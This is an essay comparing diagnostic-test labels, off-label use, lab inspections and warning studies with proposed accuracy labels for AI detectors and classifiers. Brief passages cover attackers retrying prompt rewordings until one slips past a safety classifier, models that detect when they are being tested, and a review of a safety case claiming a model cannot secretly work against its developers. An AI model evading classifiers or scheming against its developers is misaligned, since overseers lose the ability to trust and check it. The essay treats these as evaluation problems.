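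The same article cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier results. About a third showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled data, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for every percentage point that prevalence rose. If that trend were linear, specificity would fall by roughly 4 to 20 percentage points as prevalence rose from 10% to 50%. The cause is probably a difference in patients rather than prevalence itself. Clinics where a disease is common tend to see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect, and more patients with other illnesses that resemble it.

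For AI detectors, the mix of writers has a similar effect. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) calculates a minimum false positive rate using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same set of texts. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI text, and a student's writing is within a distance of 0.05 of AI text. The detector must then flag at least 75% of that student's writing. If 10% of students write like this, any such detector has an average false positive rate of at least 7.5% across all students.

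The mathematics is correct, but the 10% is an assumption. GPTZero, the detector that Isley and colleagues used, flagged at most 0.3% of essays in each admissions cycle before ChatGPT was widely used. Either far fewer than 10% of those applicants wrote in a style that resembles AI text, or GPTZero detects much less than 80% of AI text.

### Thresholds and repeated tests

That 0.3% also depends on a strict threshold. GPTZero classifies an essay as AI-written, mixed or human, with a confidence level, and Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence "AI written" results. When they also counted mixed and lower-confidence results, the false positive rate for 2022 rose to 1.6%. Each applicant submitted several essays, so the share of applicants with at least one false flag was higher, at 1.4% with the strict threshold and 6.8% with the loose one. A maker could report any of these four numbers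 as the detector's false positive rate.

Breast cancer screening has the same problem on a larger scale. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied about three million mammograms. In annual screening, 6.8% to 8.2% of examinations led to a false alarm, depending on the imaging method. Over ten years, 49.6% to 56.3% of women would have at least one false alarm. Likewise, a student who submits 40 essays to a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

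However, errors often cluster. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to judge age from recordings of young children. In tests with background noise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly judged the children to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers. After 27 queries per child, it had made that mistake at least once for 68% of the children. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 82%, so some children were more prone to misclassification than others. Either figure is alarming for a service that lets users retry an age check, because a child needs only one wrong answer to get through.

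The effect of repeating a test depends on how users combine the results. If one positive is enough, more tests catch more true cases but produce more false alarms. The FDA recognises that repeating a negative home COVID-19 test reduces the risk of missing an infection. Requiring positive results to agree produces fewer false alarms but misses more true cases. Stewart and colleagues treated a child as over 13 only if the model classified the child as over 13 and also estimated an age of at least 13, which cut the error rate for audio below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and study.

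### Measuring, predicting and improving decisions

A test can be accurate without being useful. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* separates analytical validity (the test measures the substance correctly) from clinical validity (the result is reliably linked to the patient's condition). Clinical utility means that using the test improves patients' outcomes.

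When Stewart and colleagues used Gemini to estimate children's ages from audio files, a software library encoded the files twice, so Gemini received unreadable data. There was no error message, and Gemini still returned confident answers, with an average estimated age of 36.8 for children whose average age was 7.4. A label that covered only the model would not have helped, because the fault was in the software around it.

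Prediction requires a clear definition of the condition. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes one writer who uses AI only to correct grammar and another who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence. A detector's maker and a university may disagree about whether either essay is "AI-written". If they do, the detector's sensitivity could be correct by the maker's definition but irrelevant to the university's rules.

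Medical tests also often lack evidence that they improve decisions. *GSTP1 promoter hypermethylation in prostate cancer detection* reviews a chemical change in DNA that laboratories can measure and that distinguishes some groups of cancer patients, but few studies have examined whether testing for it spares men unnecessary biopsies. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* reports that the FDA does not require proof of clinical utility for clearance or approval, although insurers increasingly ask for it. A diagnostic-style label for AI detectors could therefore be complete and still give a university no evidence that the scores lead to fairer misconduct decisions. Schnell points out that a panel needs evidence beyond a text's resemblance to AI writing to support a claim about what a student did, and further evidence to conclude that the student broke a rule.

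### Targets that adapt

The formulas work equally well for infections and essays, but they need error rates that will still apply when the test is used. A virus can mutate in a way that defeats a test, but people who want to evade an AI tool can see its result and deliberately try again. Suppose a safety classifier catches 85% of harmful prompts and an attacker tries ten different wordings. If each attempt is independent, the attacker has an 80% chance of getting at least one through. The classifier's sensitivity for single prompts is unchanged, but it is a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker.

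Writers can also make AI text harder to detect by editing and paraphrasing it. Schnell shows that when human and AI texts are equally common, even the best possible detector has an average error of at least (1 − d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. If writers' changes reduce d from 0.9 to 0.5, the minimum error rises from 5% to 25%. Longer texts can partly offset this by supplying more evidence. Schnell describes human and AI writing as "two moving families", since people adapt to AI tools and companies replace their models.

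Models are also harder to evaluate because some can detect when they are being tested, and their developers are trying to make them more capable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly work against its developers. It raises the concern that some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful. Unlike a diagnostic company, a developer may therefore make the thing being tested harder to assess as it improves its product.

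This weakens the analogy most for sensitivity. A detector's false positive rate is usually more stable, since honest writers have no reason to imitate AI, but it can still drift if they pick up AI phrasing. That drift is hard to check. Isley and colleagues could measure false positives because they had essays from before ChatGPT, but the only way to be as sure that a person wrote a new essay is to watch them write it.

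### What a label would have to state

A useful label for an AI tool would define what the tool should detect and describe the population in the test data. It would also specify the threshold, whether the error rate is per item or per person, and how to combine repeated results. The maker could print a table of positive predictive values at several prevalences, instead of a single value, and tell users how to estimate their own prevalence.

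A stated use also needs a rule for handling refusals. On six-second clips from one set of recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview wrongly classified children as over 13 in 42.5% of its valid answers about them. Stewart and colleagues calculated that this error rate would be 14.7% if a service treated everyone the model failed to assess as a child, and 80.1% if it treated them as adults.

The label would also need to give the tool's exact version and the test date. OpenAI replaced that audio model during the study, and the new one refused every yes-or-no question about age. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for AI providers, such as whether they name the version they evaluated and repeat safety tests after an update. Researchers often leave out the version too. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies of AI models, only seven of which identified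 the exact version. The newest model in each study was typically 281 days old at publication, and 35 studies included a model family that already had a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures do not describe the whole field.

Diagnostic kits have expiry dates because their chemicals degrade. With an AI model, the evidence about its performance goes out of date, even though the model's files do not degrade. Iacono argues against a universal expiry period, because a ranking of models may be obsolete after one release while a finding about students' trust in AI may last for years. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) ties retesting to events such as a model update, a revised prompt or a new type of request. Only the affected conclusions need new evidence, so evaluators can often reuse task definitions and scoring rules. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting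 format, has entries for retesting triggers and for retiring an evaluation.

Event triggers are better in principle, but they work only if someone notices the event. A university cannot respond to an update the maker has not announced, or to a new paraphrasing tool it has never heard of. A date after which the maker no longer vouches for the figures would protect users in those cases. The maker would have to use judgment to set that date, which is why the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case ask developers to justify how long their conclusions remain valid.

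Some figures would be unreliable even with an early expiry date. A maker can report how a classifier performed against particular attacks with a fixed number of attempts, but it cannot promise the same sensitivity against attacks nobody has invented yet. The label should list that sensitivity as "not established", as the Rapid fFN insert does for untested cutoffs.

### What calculation can prove about misuse

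Calculation can show that a published accuracy figure does not support a particular use. If 1% of a university's essays are AI-written, most flags from the detector in the first example are wrong, so the university cannot justify punishing students on flags alone. That conclusion depends on the inputs, and a university that does not know what share of its essays are AI-written cannot be sure which row of the table applies. The formula also cannot establish whether a particular student cheated, or how many universities punish students on a score alone.

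Use outside the label does not have to be harmful. Two thirds of the positive antigen results among people without symptoms in Wisconsin were false, but Pray and colleagues still saw a place for cheap, fast screening. They advised considering a PCR test after a positive result in someone without symptoms, and after a negative result in someone with them. With that second test, the unauthorised use could find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed, but if a university skipped it, many healthy students would have to isolate for no reason. We can't predict from arithmetic whether a university will do the second test.

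## Diagnostic tests used outside their labels: inspections, surveys and case reports

Companies developed blood glucose meters for people with diabetes to use at home. Hospitals adopted the same meters because a nurse can prick a patient's finger and get a result at the bedside without waiting for the laboratory. Many hospitals used them on critically ill patients, a group most makers had not studied. In November 2014 the US government told hospitals what they must do to keep using the meters this way, but it withdrew the instructions within four months.

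### From home use to intensive care

*Glucose Meters in Critically Ill Patients* (Nichols, 2015) describes the use of the meters in ambulances, nursing homes, cruise ships and the Space Shuttle. Hospital staff used them for anything from a quick check to the hourly readings that guide intensive insulin treatment. However, the makers had tested them mainly on people with diabetes who were otherwise healthy. Hospital patients may have very few red blood cells, poor circulation or abnormally acidic blood, and many receive oxygen or intravenous drugs. Any of these can distort a reading. If a reading is falsely high, staff may give too much insulin and cause hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood sugar that can be fatal.

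Manufacturers contributed to the spread. In guidance from 2020, the FDA said that they had submitted most meters for review with claims for home use, even when they meant to sell them to health professionals. Clearance for home use automatically gave a meter "waived" status under CLIA, the law on laboratory quality, so staff without laboratory training could use it. A manufacturer could therefore supply hospitals without paying for studies of very sick patients. In answers attached to CMS's *Reissuance of S&C 15-11 As DRAFT ONLY* (2015), the FDA said that manufacturers commonly marketed the meters for use in health care facilities on many types of patients. Under American law, such marketing can be evidence of a wider intended use. The FDA said it was encouraging manufacturers to submit new data and drafting new guidance for them.

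The makers did state in the package inserts that they had not evaluated the meters in critically ill patients. In January 2014, the FDA issued draft guidance setting out what a maker would need to claim this use. According to O'Reilly (2015), writing in the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, each study would need at least 50 samples from a surgical intensive care unit and 50 from a medical one. New York State's health department soon warned laboratories to stop using meters in critical care and at health fairs until they met the requirements for off-label use.

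### How the CLIA rule works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two federal health insurance programmes, also administers CLIA. It sent its instructions to state inspectors on November 21, 2014, in *Directions on the Off-Label/Modified Use of Waived Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems (BGMS)*.

CLIA places tests in three categories: waived, moderate complexity and high complexity. Waived tests are supposed to be so simple that they carry little risk of error. A laboratory that performs only these tests needs a certificate of waiver, which cost $150 every two years, and must follow the manufacturers' instructions. It has no routine inspections, and its staff need no particular qualifications.

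To apply the rule, a laboratory first compares its use of a test with the maker's stated intended use, limitations and precautions. If a meter's instructions allow a haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) between 20% and 65%, testing a patient whose haematocrit is 18% is off-label. Testing a critically ill patient is also off-label if the instructions contain a limitation for that group.

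Off-label use is legal, but it makes the test high-complexity, whatever its previous category. The maker's data do not cover the new use, so the laboratory must establish its own performance figures, including accuracy, precision, the effect of interfering substances and the range of results it can report. It must also run regular quality control and take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation checks its results on samples with known values.

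The staffing rules also change. The laboratory needs a qualified director, supervisors and a clinical consultant. The person who performs the test must generally be a doctor, have a science degree, or have at least an associate degree in laboratory science or equivalent education and training. A clinic with only a certificate of waiver must also get a different certificate.

A hospital could avoid all this by following the label. For patients the label doesn't cover, it could send blood to its central laboratory or buy a bedside device without the limitation. If inspectors found off-label use that did not meet the high-complexity requirements, they would issue a written statement of deficiencies. The hospital would usually have up to 12 months to comply, or less for serious violations.

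FDA labelling law puts duties on the maker of a test, but CLIA makes the same label enforceable against the laboratory. A hospital may use a test outside its label if it produces the evidence for that use that the maker lacks. Under an equivalent rule for AI detectors, a university could use scores in a way the maker advises against only after measuring the detector's error rate on its own students' work.

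### Why CMS withdrew the memo

Few hospitals could meet those conditions at every bedside. AACC, an association of laboratory professionals, supported enforcement in principle but warned that many of the nurses, technicians and medical assistants who did the testing would not qualify, and it asked for a transition period. Westgard (2015), in the opinion piece *CMS goes off-off-label*, argued that hospitals had used the meters off-label for years without trouble from inspectors, and that this had become "an implicit endorsement". CMS replied to such complaints that the memo contained no new policy. Both were right, because the rule already existed but inspectors had not been enforcing it.

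Doctors also argued that obeying the label could hurt patients. O'Reilly quotes Bosler, a pathologist at Cleveland Clinic, who feared that restricting the meters would do more harm than good by delaying the diagnosis of low blood sugar. A laboratory measurement may be more accurate, but it takes longer, and a patient's blood sugar can change in the meantime. Herbek, then president of the College of American Pathologists, made a similar point about delays but agreed that hospitals should never use the meters for "tight glycemic control", in which staff adjust insulin to keep blood sugar within a narrow range.

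Herbek also objected that "critically ill" was too vague. He wanted labels to name the specific conditions that make a fingerstick sample unreliable, such as shock, severe dehydration and very low blood pressure. Neither the FDA nor CMS would define the term, and CMS told each hospital to write its own definition.

The two agencies disagreed on what else the label excluded. In the 2015 document, CMS said that the meters were intended only for monitoring people with known diabetes, and that using them on other populations was off-label. A few pages later, the FDA said that the labelling did not limit use in patients who were not critically ill, so such use was not off-label. A hospital that tested a non-diabetic patient on an ordinary ward was therefore using the meter off-label according to CMS but not according to the FDA.

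On March 13, 2015, CMS withdrew the memo "temporarily" and reissued it as a draft for comment. The new version said that off-label use "is NOT prohibited". Nichols took the withdrawal to mean that inspectors would stop citing hospitals for now, while Westgard expected them to keep raising the issue. In a statement published later in 2015, Klonoff and colleagues still called for a moratorium on the plan to cite hospitals, according to MLO's *Glucose meters* (2020).

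CMS still lists the memo as a draft, but the regulation behind it remains in force, and inspectors cited three hospitals in one health system for violating the high-complexity rules. Withdrawing the memo therefore left hospitals' legal duty unchanged but made them less sure whether it would be enforced.

### One meter's label caught up with its use

Nova Biomedical dealt with the problem by extending its label. The FDA had cleared its StatStrip glucose meter for hospital use in 2006, but not for critically ill patients. In September 2014, Pharmacy Times' *Blood Glucose Meter Receives FDA Clearance for Critically Ill Hospital Patients* (2014) reported that StatStrip had become the first meter cleared for such patients. The clearance covered blood from veins and arteries, and heel samples from newborns. It did not cover fingersticks, the usual way of using a meter, until the FDA added them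 in July 2018, according to Healio's *FDA clears first glucose meter for critically ill patients* (2018). MLO reported that Nova's submissions drew on more than 20,000 paired measurements.

Other makers were slow to get the same clearance. In March 2024, Nova Biomedical (2024) still advertised its test strip as the only one that had it. A company that expects hospitals to keep buying its meter for off-label use has little commercial reason to fund a large study, unless inspectors are likely to object.

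The FDA tried to make the official route easier. In 2019 the American Hospital Association welcomed a new draft of the agency's guidance, saying it would give hospital meters "automatic" waived status and exempt them from the high-complexity rules (AHA, 2019). In the final 2020 guidance, however, the FDA expected to classify newly cleared hospital meters as moderate complexity, though makers could apply for a waiver and clearance at the same time. It advised makers to test the meters with untrained users so that the evidence would reflect how the meters are used on wards.

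### How hospitals interpreted "critically ill"

At a laboratory conference covered by CAP Today, a speaker asked the audience how their hospitals had handled glucose testing in critically ill patients. About 12% said their hospitals had removed meters from intensive care, and 15% said their hospitals excluded patients with certain diagnoses. Another 26% said their hospitals had written their own exclusion criteria, 26% said they had taken another approach and 21% said they had done nothing. People who attend such a session probably know more about the issue than most, so the share of all hospitals that had done nothing may well have been higher.

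Writing exclusion criteria did not necessarily change much about how hospitals used their meters. University of Toledo Medical Center's *Point of Care (POC) Glucose Testing on Critically Ill Patients* (2015, revised January 2025) bans the hospital's Roche meters for the critically ill, but defines a critically ill patient as someone on a ventilator whose average arterial pressure is below 60 despite drugs to raise it. A patient in shock who is not on a ventilator does not meet that definition. The hospital can therefore follow its policy and still use the meter on many people whom most doctors would call critically ill.

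Ohio State University's hospital took the limitations in the insert more literally. In January 2016 it introduced a checklist called BRAVE, which stands for blood pressure, refill of the capillaries, acidosis, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and oedema. If a patient meets the criteria, staff should take blood from a vein or artery instead of a finger. A nurse makes the assessment, and the meter's software displays a set of questions before the test can run.

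Even with a clear rule, staff at first often recorded that a patient met the criteria and then chose a fingerstick sample anyway. Compliance improved gradually after intensive training, with stickers on patients' doors as reminders. The hospital also had to exempt operating theatres, where vasopressors are routine. For patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, doctors order glucose tests every hour or two. Following the label would mean repeated needle sticks into veins or a permanent line, with a risk of infection.

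Ohio State's experience is a useful comparison for AI tools with built-in limits. Staff there saw an on-screen prompt at the right moment, but they still needed training, and the correct procedure sometimes conflicted with another duty of care. The hospital did not publish a count of patients who avoided harm.

### Whether the off-label readings were wrong

"Not evaluated in critically ill patients" means that evidence is missing, and later research suggests that the meters often worked. CAP Today describes a study by Zhang and colleagues at Washington University, prompted by the citations of three hospitals in their health system. The researchers searched about 1.2 million meter readings and 570,000 laboratory results for pairs taken close together from the same patient. Among pairs collected within a minute of each other, 95% of meter readings in intensive care and 91% on other wards fell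 within one of the FDA's error limits. Both figures missed the agency's 98% target, but the meters did no worse in intensive care, where their use was off-label, than on the wards where hospitals used them routinely.

A smaller study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared 854 pairs and found no link between the severity of a patient's illness and the size of the error. About 98% of the discrepancies were too small to matter clinically. The researchers still advised against fingerstick samples in patients with severe dehydration, low blood pressure or shock.

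These results support Herbek's criticism of the label. Intensive care is a location, and the conditions that distort a reading do not always occur there. Ohio State found that most patients who met its criteria were in the heart hospital. If many intensive care patients have normal circulation, their accurate readings will hide errors in the few who do not. Excluding everyone in intensive care would deny some patients a fast and reliable test and miss patients elsewhere who need a different one.

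The studies also can't rule out rare, extreme errors, because an average across thousands of patients would barely change if a handful had readings ten times too high.

### Thirteen deaths from maltose interference

Errors of that size had already killed people. Some test strips use an enzyme called GDH-PQQ, which reacts with maltose, xylose and galactose as well as glucose. Certain medicines contain these other sugars or break down into them in the body. One is Extraneal, a fluid used in peritoneal dialysis for kidney failure. A patient on Extraneal may have dangerously low blood sugar while the meter shows a high reading. Staff then give insulin, which lowers the patient's blood sugar further.

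The FDA described the deaths in a notice to health professionals on August 13, 2009, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs reproduced in *Glucose Monitoring Test Strips that utilize Glucose Dehydrogenase Pyrroloquinoline Quinone (GDH-PQQ) methodology* (2009). From 1997 to 2009, the FDA received 13 reports of deaths with documented interference from other sugars. All the deaths occurred in health care facilities, and ten of the patients were receiving Extraneal. In one case the meter read 200 milligrams per decilitre when the laboratory result was 19, and in another it read 193 when the true figure was 8.

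Six of the 13 deaths had occurred since the start of 2008, "despite FDA's efforts to communicate the risk". The agency had issued a safety alert in 2005, two items in its patient safety news in 2006 and several more warnings in 2008. The strips were regulated diagnostic products, so their makers also had to state known interference in the package insert.

The warnings may have prevented some deaths even though the pace of reported deaths rose, from seven in eleven years to six in under two. Warnings can make hospitals more likely to recognise and report a death that they would once have blamed on the patient's illness, and more patients may have been using the medicines involved. The reports also leave out any patient who survived because a nurse remembered the warning. The 13 cases show that the strips could mislead staff into giving a fatal treatment, and that some staff did not receive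 or act on the warnings. The death rate is unknown because the FDA had no count of how many people on these medicines had been tested with the strips.

Following the limitation was also difficult. The nurse using the meter had to know which enzyme the strip used, which medicines contained or produced the other sugars, and whether the patient was taking one of them. An unconscious patient could not tell the nurse. The FDA therefore told facilities never to use the strips on patients whose medicines they could not determine, and advised them to avoid the strips altogether.

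The VA built the same advice into its hospitals' routines. Each facility had to identify its meters by October 16, 2009. It could then switch to a type that did not react with the other sugars, or keep the old meters, list the patients at risk and train its staff. The VA also removed the interfering medicines from the ordinary menus in its computerised ordering system, so doctors could order them only through a consultation or a special order that displayed the risk. Switching meters is the most reliable of these measures because it works even if nobody remembers the warning. The alert required managers to record that they had taken these steps, but not whether readings became safer.

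### Inspections of laboratories that run simple tests

Inspections can supply the rates that case reports lack. Around 2000, state inspectors in Colorado and Ohio visited a random sample of 200 laboratories that performed waived tests or simple microscopy. About half did not follow the maker's instructions, did not have them on site or were running tests they had no authorisation to perform, according to *CLIA Enrollment and Certification*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Scott's *The Labs No One Inspects* later overstated the finding by giving 50% as the share that ignored or lacked instructions alone.

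CMS extended the visits to eight more states and then nationwide. CMS (2002) reported the eight-state results, and *Good Laboratory Practices for Waived Testing Sites* (Howerton, Anderson and colleagues) analysed the national ones.

| | Eight states, by 2001 | National visits, 2002–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories visited | about 460 | 4,214 |
| Did not have current instructions | 32% | 12% |
| Did not perform required quality control | 32% | 21% |
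| Did not follow current instructions | 16% | no overall figure |
| Did not check instructions for changes | not reported | 21% of 3,317 |

The fall from 32% to 12% is weak evidence of improvement. In the national visits, inspectors chose the laboratories, partly for convenience, and participation was voluntary. CMS also announced its visits by letter and telephone, so a laboratory had time to find or order a missing insert. This selection and advance notice probably made the figures look better than normal practice. But few laboratories refused a visit, and the mix of clinics, nursing homes and other facilities resembled the national one.

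Most of these failures concern procedure. For example, 6% of sites ignored expiry dates and 3% stored materials incorrectly. CMS also learned that some laboratories cut stool test cards, which detect hidden blood, into halves or thirds to save money. This changes the amount of chemical on each piece, so the test may miss bleeding caused by bowel cancer. Other sites used a tool for the wrong purpose, such as diagnosing diabetes with glucose meters whose instructions did not include diagnosis.

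Staff turnover and limited training also help explain why instructions went unread. In the national visits, 43% of sites had changed testing staff in the previous year. In one study of laboratories in four north-western states, 77% of training took a day or less. In another study of the same network, 17% of staff had initially trained themselves from the instructions. Where a clinic had lost the insert, a new employee might have learned the test only from a colleague. A better-written insert would help only if it reached the person doing the test.

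Howerton and colleagues did not measure how often these lapses produced wrong results or harmed patients. The inspectors also had no comparison group of laboratories using the same tests without instructions. Their figures show how many sites departed from the label, but not how much misuse the instructions prevented, because the majority that complied might have worked carefully anyway.

CMS believed the visits themselves helped. Preliminary follow-up suggested laboratories kept up the practices they had learned, although the agency published no figures on this. CMS continued to visit about 2% of waived laboratories each year until 2016, when it ended the programme to concentrate on laboratories where doctors perform microscopy.

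Meanwhile, waived testing grew. Scott reports 67,294 waived-only sites in 1993, or 44% of laboratories, and 186,746, or 71%, after the visits ended. By May 2023 the share was 80% among laboratories outside exempt states, according to CMS's *CLIA Laboratories by CLIA Certificate Type (Non-Exempt Only)* (2023). These sites' main federal duty is to follow the manufacturer's instructions, and CMS has stopped routinely checking whether they do. The inspection data are now more than twenty years old.

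### Products marked "for research use only"

Some products carry a label that excludes patient care. American rules let companies sell diagnostic products that are still in the research phase without FDA review if the label states that they are for research only and not for diagnostic procedures. In guidance published in 2013, the FDA complained that companies were distributing such products for clinical use, and that patients were receiving diagnoses from tests with unproven performance.

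The complaint does not include a rate, and the FDA struggled to decide whom to hold responsible. Its 2011 draft advised makers not to sell these products to laboratories they knew were using them on patients. After objections, the final version dropped that advice and focused on the maker's conduct. If a company's advertising or technical support shows that it intends clinical use, the agency can treat the research label as false and send a warning letter. A laboratory that buys the product and builds its own test around it is largely outside this process.

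A research-only label is therefore weak because it relieves the maker of the duty to prove that a test works, while buyers can still get the test for use on patients. AI developers could use a "research preview" label in the same way, unless a regulator also looked at their sales and marketing.

### Drug screens and prenatal screens without confirmation

Hospitals often screen urine for drugs using antibodies that react to a whole class of substances. The method is quick, but foods and legal medicines can trigger a positive result. The package inserts of FDA-cleared screens commonly describe a positive as preliminary and require confirmation with a more specific method, such as mass spectrometry, which identifies individual molecules. In 2024 The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers the justice system, reported that hospitals had referred new mothers to child welfare agencies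 after positive screens that the hospitals had not confirmed. One mother had eaten a salad containing poppy seeds, which can carry traces of opiates.

The warning on the insert was probably of little use to the people who made the most serious decisions. A laboratory worker sees the insert, but a social worker may see only the word "positive". The need for confirmation has to be on the report itself, or the hospital has to wait for the second test before it contacts anyone. Waiting is also risky, because a newborn who is in danger could go home in the meantime.

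Laboratories also sometimes fail to confirm results in routine testing. In the national inspections of waived laboratories, 6% of sites did not perform follow-up tests that the instructions required, such as those for some throat infection kits. That figure does not include doctors or agencies that act on a preliminary result before the confirmation arrives, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens with drug screens.

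Because the prenatal screens were laboratory-developed tests, they had no comparable FDA-reviewed label. Some patients treated the results as diagnoses, and some hospitals reported mothers based on an unconfirmed drug screen, so the same mistake occurred with and without a regulated label.

Comparing the two tests does not show whether the label made a difference, because they also differ in their users, the urgency of the decision and what patients had heard from advertising. Nobody counted unconfirmed decisions for either test, so a regulated label might have prevented many of them or very few. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give similar users the same result with and without the warning and compare what they do.

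## Experiments on whether warnings change what users do

In April 2021, Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues asked 360 American adults what they would do after receiving home COVID-19 test results (*Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, 2022). The results were identical for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned participants to read the instructions that the FDA had authorised for the Ellume home test, instructions of similar length that the researchers had designed, or no instructions. Participants imagined being Jamie, an unvaccinated 45-year-old who lives with two other people. In three of the four scenarios, Jamie had symptoms, had recently been close to an infected person, or both.

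Home tests miss many infections, so in those three scenarios Jamie should have quarantined even after a negative result. With the authorised instructions, 33% of participants failed to choose quarantine, compared with 24% of those without instructions and 14% of those with the redesigned ones. The 19-point gap between the two sets of instructions is good evidence that wording matters, since the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 6 to 31 points. Participants given the authorised instructions also did worse than those given none, but that 9-point difference could easily be due to chance. After a positive result, 95% chose quarantine whatever they had read.

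A label can fail because people don't read it, don't understand it, or understand it but don't follow it. Woloshin and colleagues largely removed the first problem by repeating the instructions on each relevant page of the survey. Participants in the group without instructions could download the full leaflet, but only 14% did. The decision was hypothetical, so nobody had to stay at home.

### Reading and understanding

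*The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews research on medicines sold without a prescription. In one study, 42% of participants said they read the whole label when they first took a medicine. In another, 48% said they always read the instructions for pain relievers. The true figures may be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. Eye-tracking studies suggest that shoppers spend less time looking at warnings than at other parts of the package, such as the brand name.

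People who do read a label usually understand its individual statements. The FDA normally expects at least 90% correct answers on each concept in comprehension studies of consumer genetic tests, and Innolitics reports average scores of 90.7% to 96.1% in a study for one of 23andMe's tests. Ostergren (2015) found a lower average, 79.1%, for sample genetic reports on subjects such as Alzheimer's risk, diabetes and inherited disorders, with higher scores for simpler material such as a summary of carrier screening. The two studies used different reports and questions, so their scores can't be compared directly. But a company that has to reach 90% has a reason to keep rewriting its report until readers pass.

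An average can also hide a misunderstanding about what the test is for. *Capillary whole-blood IgG-IgM COVID-19 self-test as a serological screening tool* reports that 149 of 167 people correctly answered all ten questions about the instructions for a home antibody test. About 17 of the other 18 missed that the test does not detect the virus itself. An instructor could likewise know how to run an AI detector but mistakenly believe that its percentage is the probability of cheating.

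### From understanding to action

Companies that want to sell a prescription drug over the counter often run separate studies of whether consumers understand the label and how they use the drug. Catlin and Brass describe both kinds of study for omeprazole, a heartburn drug, and lovastatin, which lowers cholesterol.

| Drug | What participants understood | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Omeprazole | 95% knew the dose was one tablet; 91% knew to take it for 14 days | 19% did not meet all six of the label's criteria for using it; 21% did not follow the dosing schedule |
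| Lovastatin | More than 90% understood its purpose, dose and frequency | Of 209 people who thought they could start at once, 3 were correct on every criterion |

Misunderstanding alone cannot easily explain the lovastatin result. If 90% of people understood each of six criteria and their errors were independent, 53% would understand all six. Participants also had to apply the criteria to themselves, and they may not have known facts such as their own cholesterol level. The figure of 3 in 209 overstates the failure because it leaves out people who correctly decided not to start the drug. Catlin and Brass add that small departures from a label often don't affect safety. As with the laboratory inspections, the figures don't measure how much misuse the label prevented.

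Better instructions can improve one step of a test without improving others. *Adequacy of Serial Self-performed SARS-CoV-2 Rapid Antigen Detection Testing*, a Canadian study of workers who tested themselves for COVID-19, found that a redesigned quick guide helped untrained users read faint lines about as accurately as professionals had read other rapid tests. It found no link between the new guide and better performance of the steps that produce those lines.

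Regulators sometimes accept a test even though they expect users to make mistakes. Malone's *The Next Step for HIV Home Testing* describes a trial in which 5,798 people took home an HIV test that was nearly identical to a professional version. Its sensitivity was 93.0%, compared with 99.3% for the professional test, and the company could not determine why eight infections went undetected. An FDA reviewer warned the agency's advisers that "users always take shortcuts, and few read the labeling". The advisers still backed the test unanimously. The FDA had estimated that in its first year the test would find 45,000 infections that would otherwise go undetected and give about 3,800 infected people a false negative.

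Better information doesn't always change doctors' decisions either. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* combines 62 trials in which researchers told patients or clinicians about a patient's risk of heart disease. This made people's perception of the risk two to three times as accurate as in the comparison groups. In the seven trials that measured prescribing, the odds that clinicians prescribed preventive medicine were 1.16 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.69. That range includes both no effect and an increase of more than half in the odds. Patients' overall risk scores also fell slightly, so the information did have some benefit.

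A similar review, *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, found no clear effect on drinking in three studies with 239 participants. Both reviews cover information about a person's health, whereas a detector's warning is about the tool's reliability. The detector's warning may also be easier to follow, because an instructor only has to hold off on an accusation, not give up alcohol.

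### Warnings about prescription drugs

Prescription records include everyone who takes a drug, unlike the reports of deaths from maltose interference, so researchers can compare the drug's use before and after a warning.

*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) studied the effect of warnings about a heartburn drug that could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in people with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. In June 1998, the FDA added these contraindications to the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals. The study compared the records of 24,840 users in the year before with those of 22,459 users in the year after, from two managed care organisations and a state programme for people on low incomes.

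| | Users with a contraindication, year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| First managed care organisation | 26% | 24% |
| Second managed care organisation | 30% | 28% |
| State programme | 60% | 58% |

Even patients who started the drug after the warning were only slightly less likely to have a contraindication. The number of users also fell by about 10%. Some doctors could have stopped prescribing cisapride altogether, but enrolment in the three programmes may also have changed. In March 2000, after several label changes, the manufacturer decided that general prescription access still posed unacceptable risks (Pharmaceutical Online, 2000).

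The cisapride warning had one of the weaker effects found for drug warnings. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes* summarises a 2012 review by Dusetzina and colleagues of 49 studies, covering 16 drugs or drug classes. Advice to run extra tests on patients had little or only temporary effect. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together did change practice, but often months or years later, so the one-year cisapride study could have missed a delayed response. Advice against using a drug in a particular group of patients often led to large falls in its use in that group.

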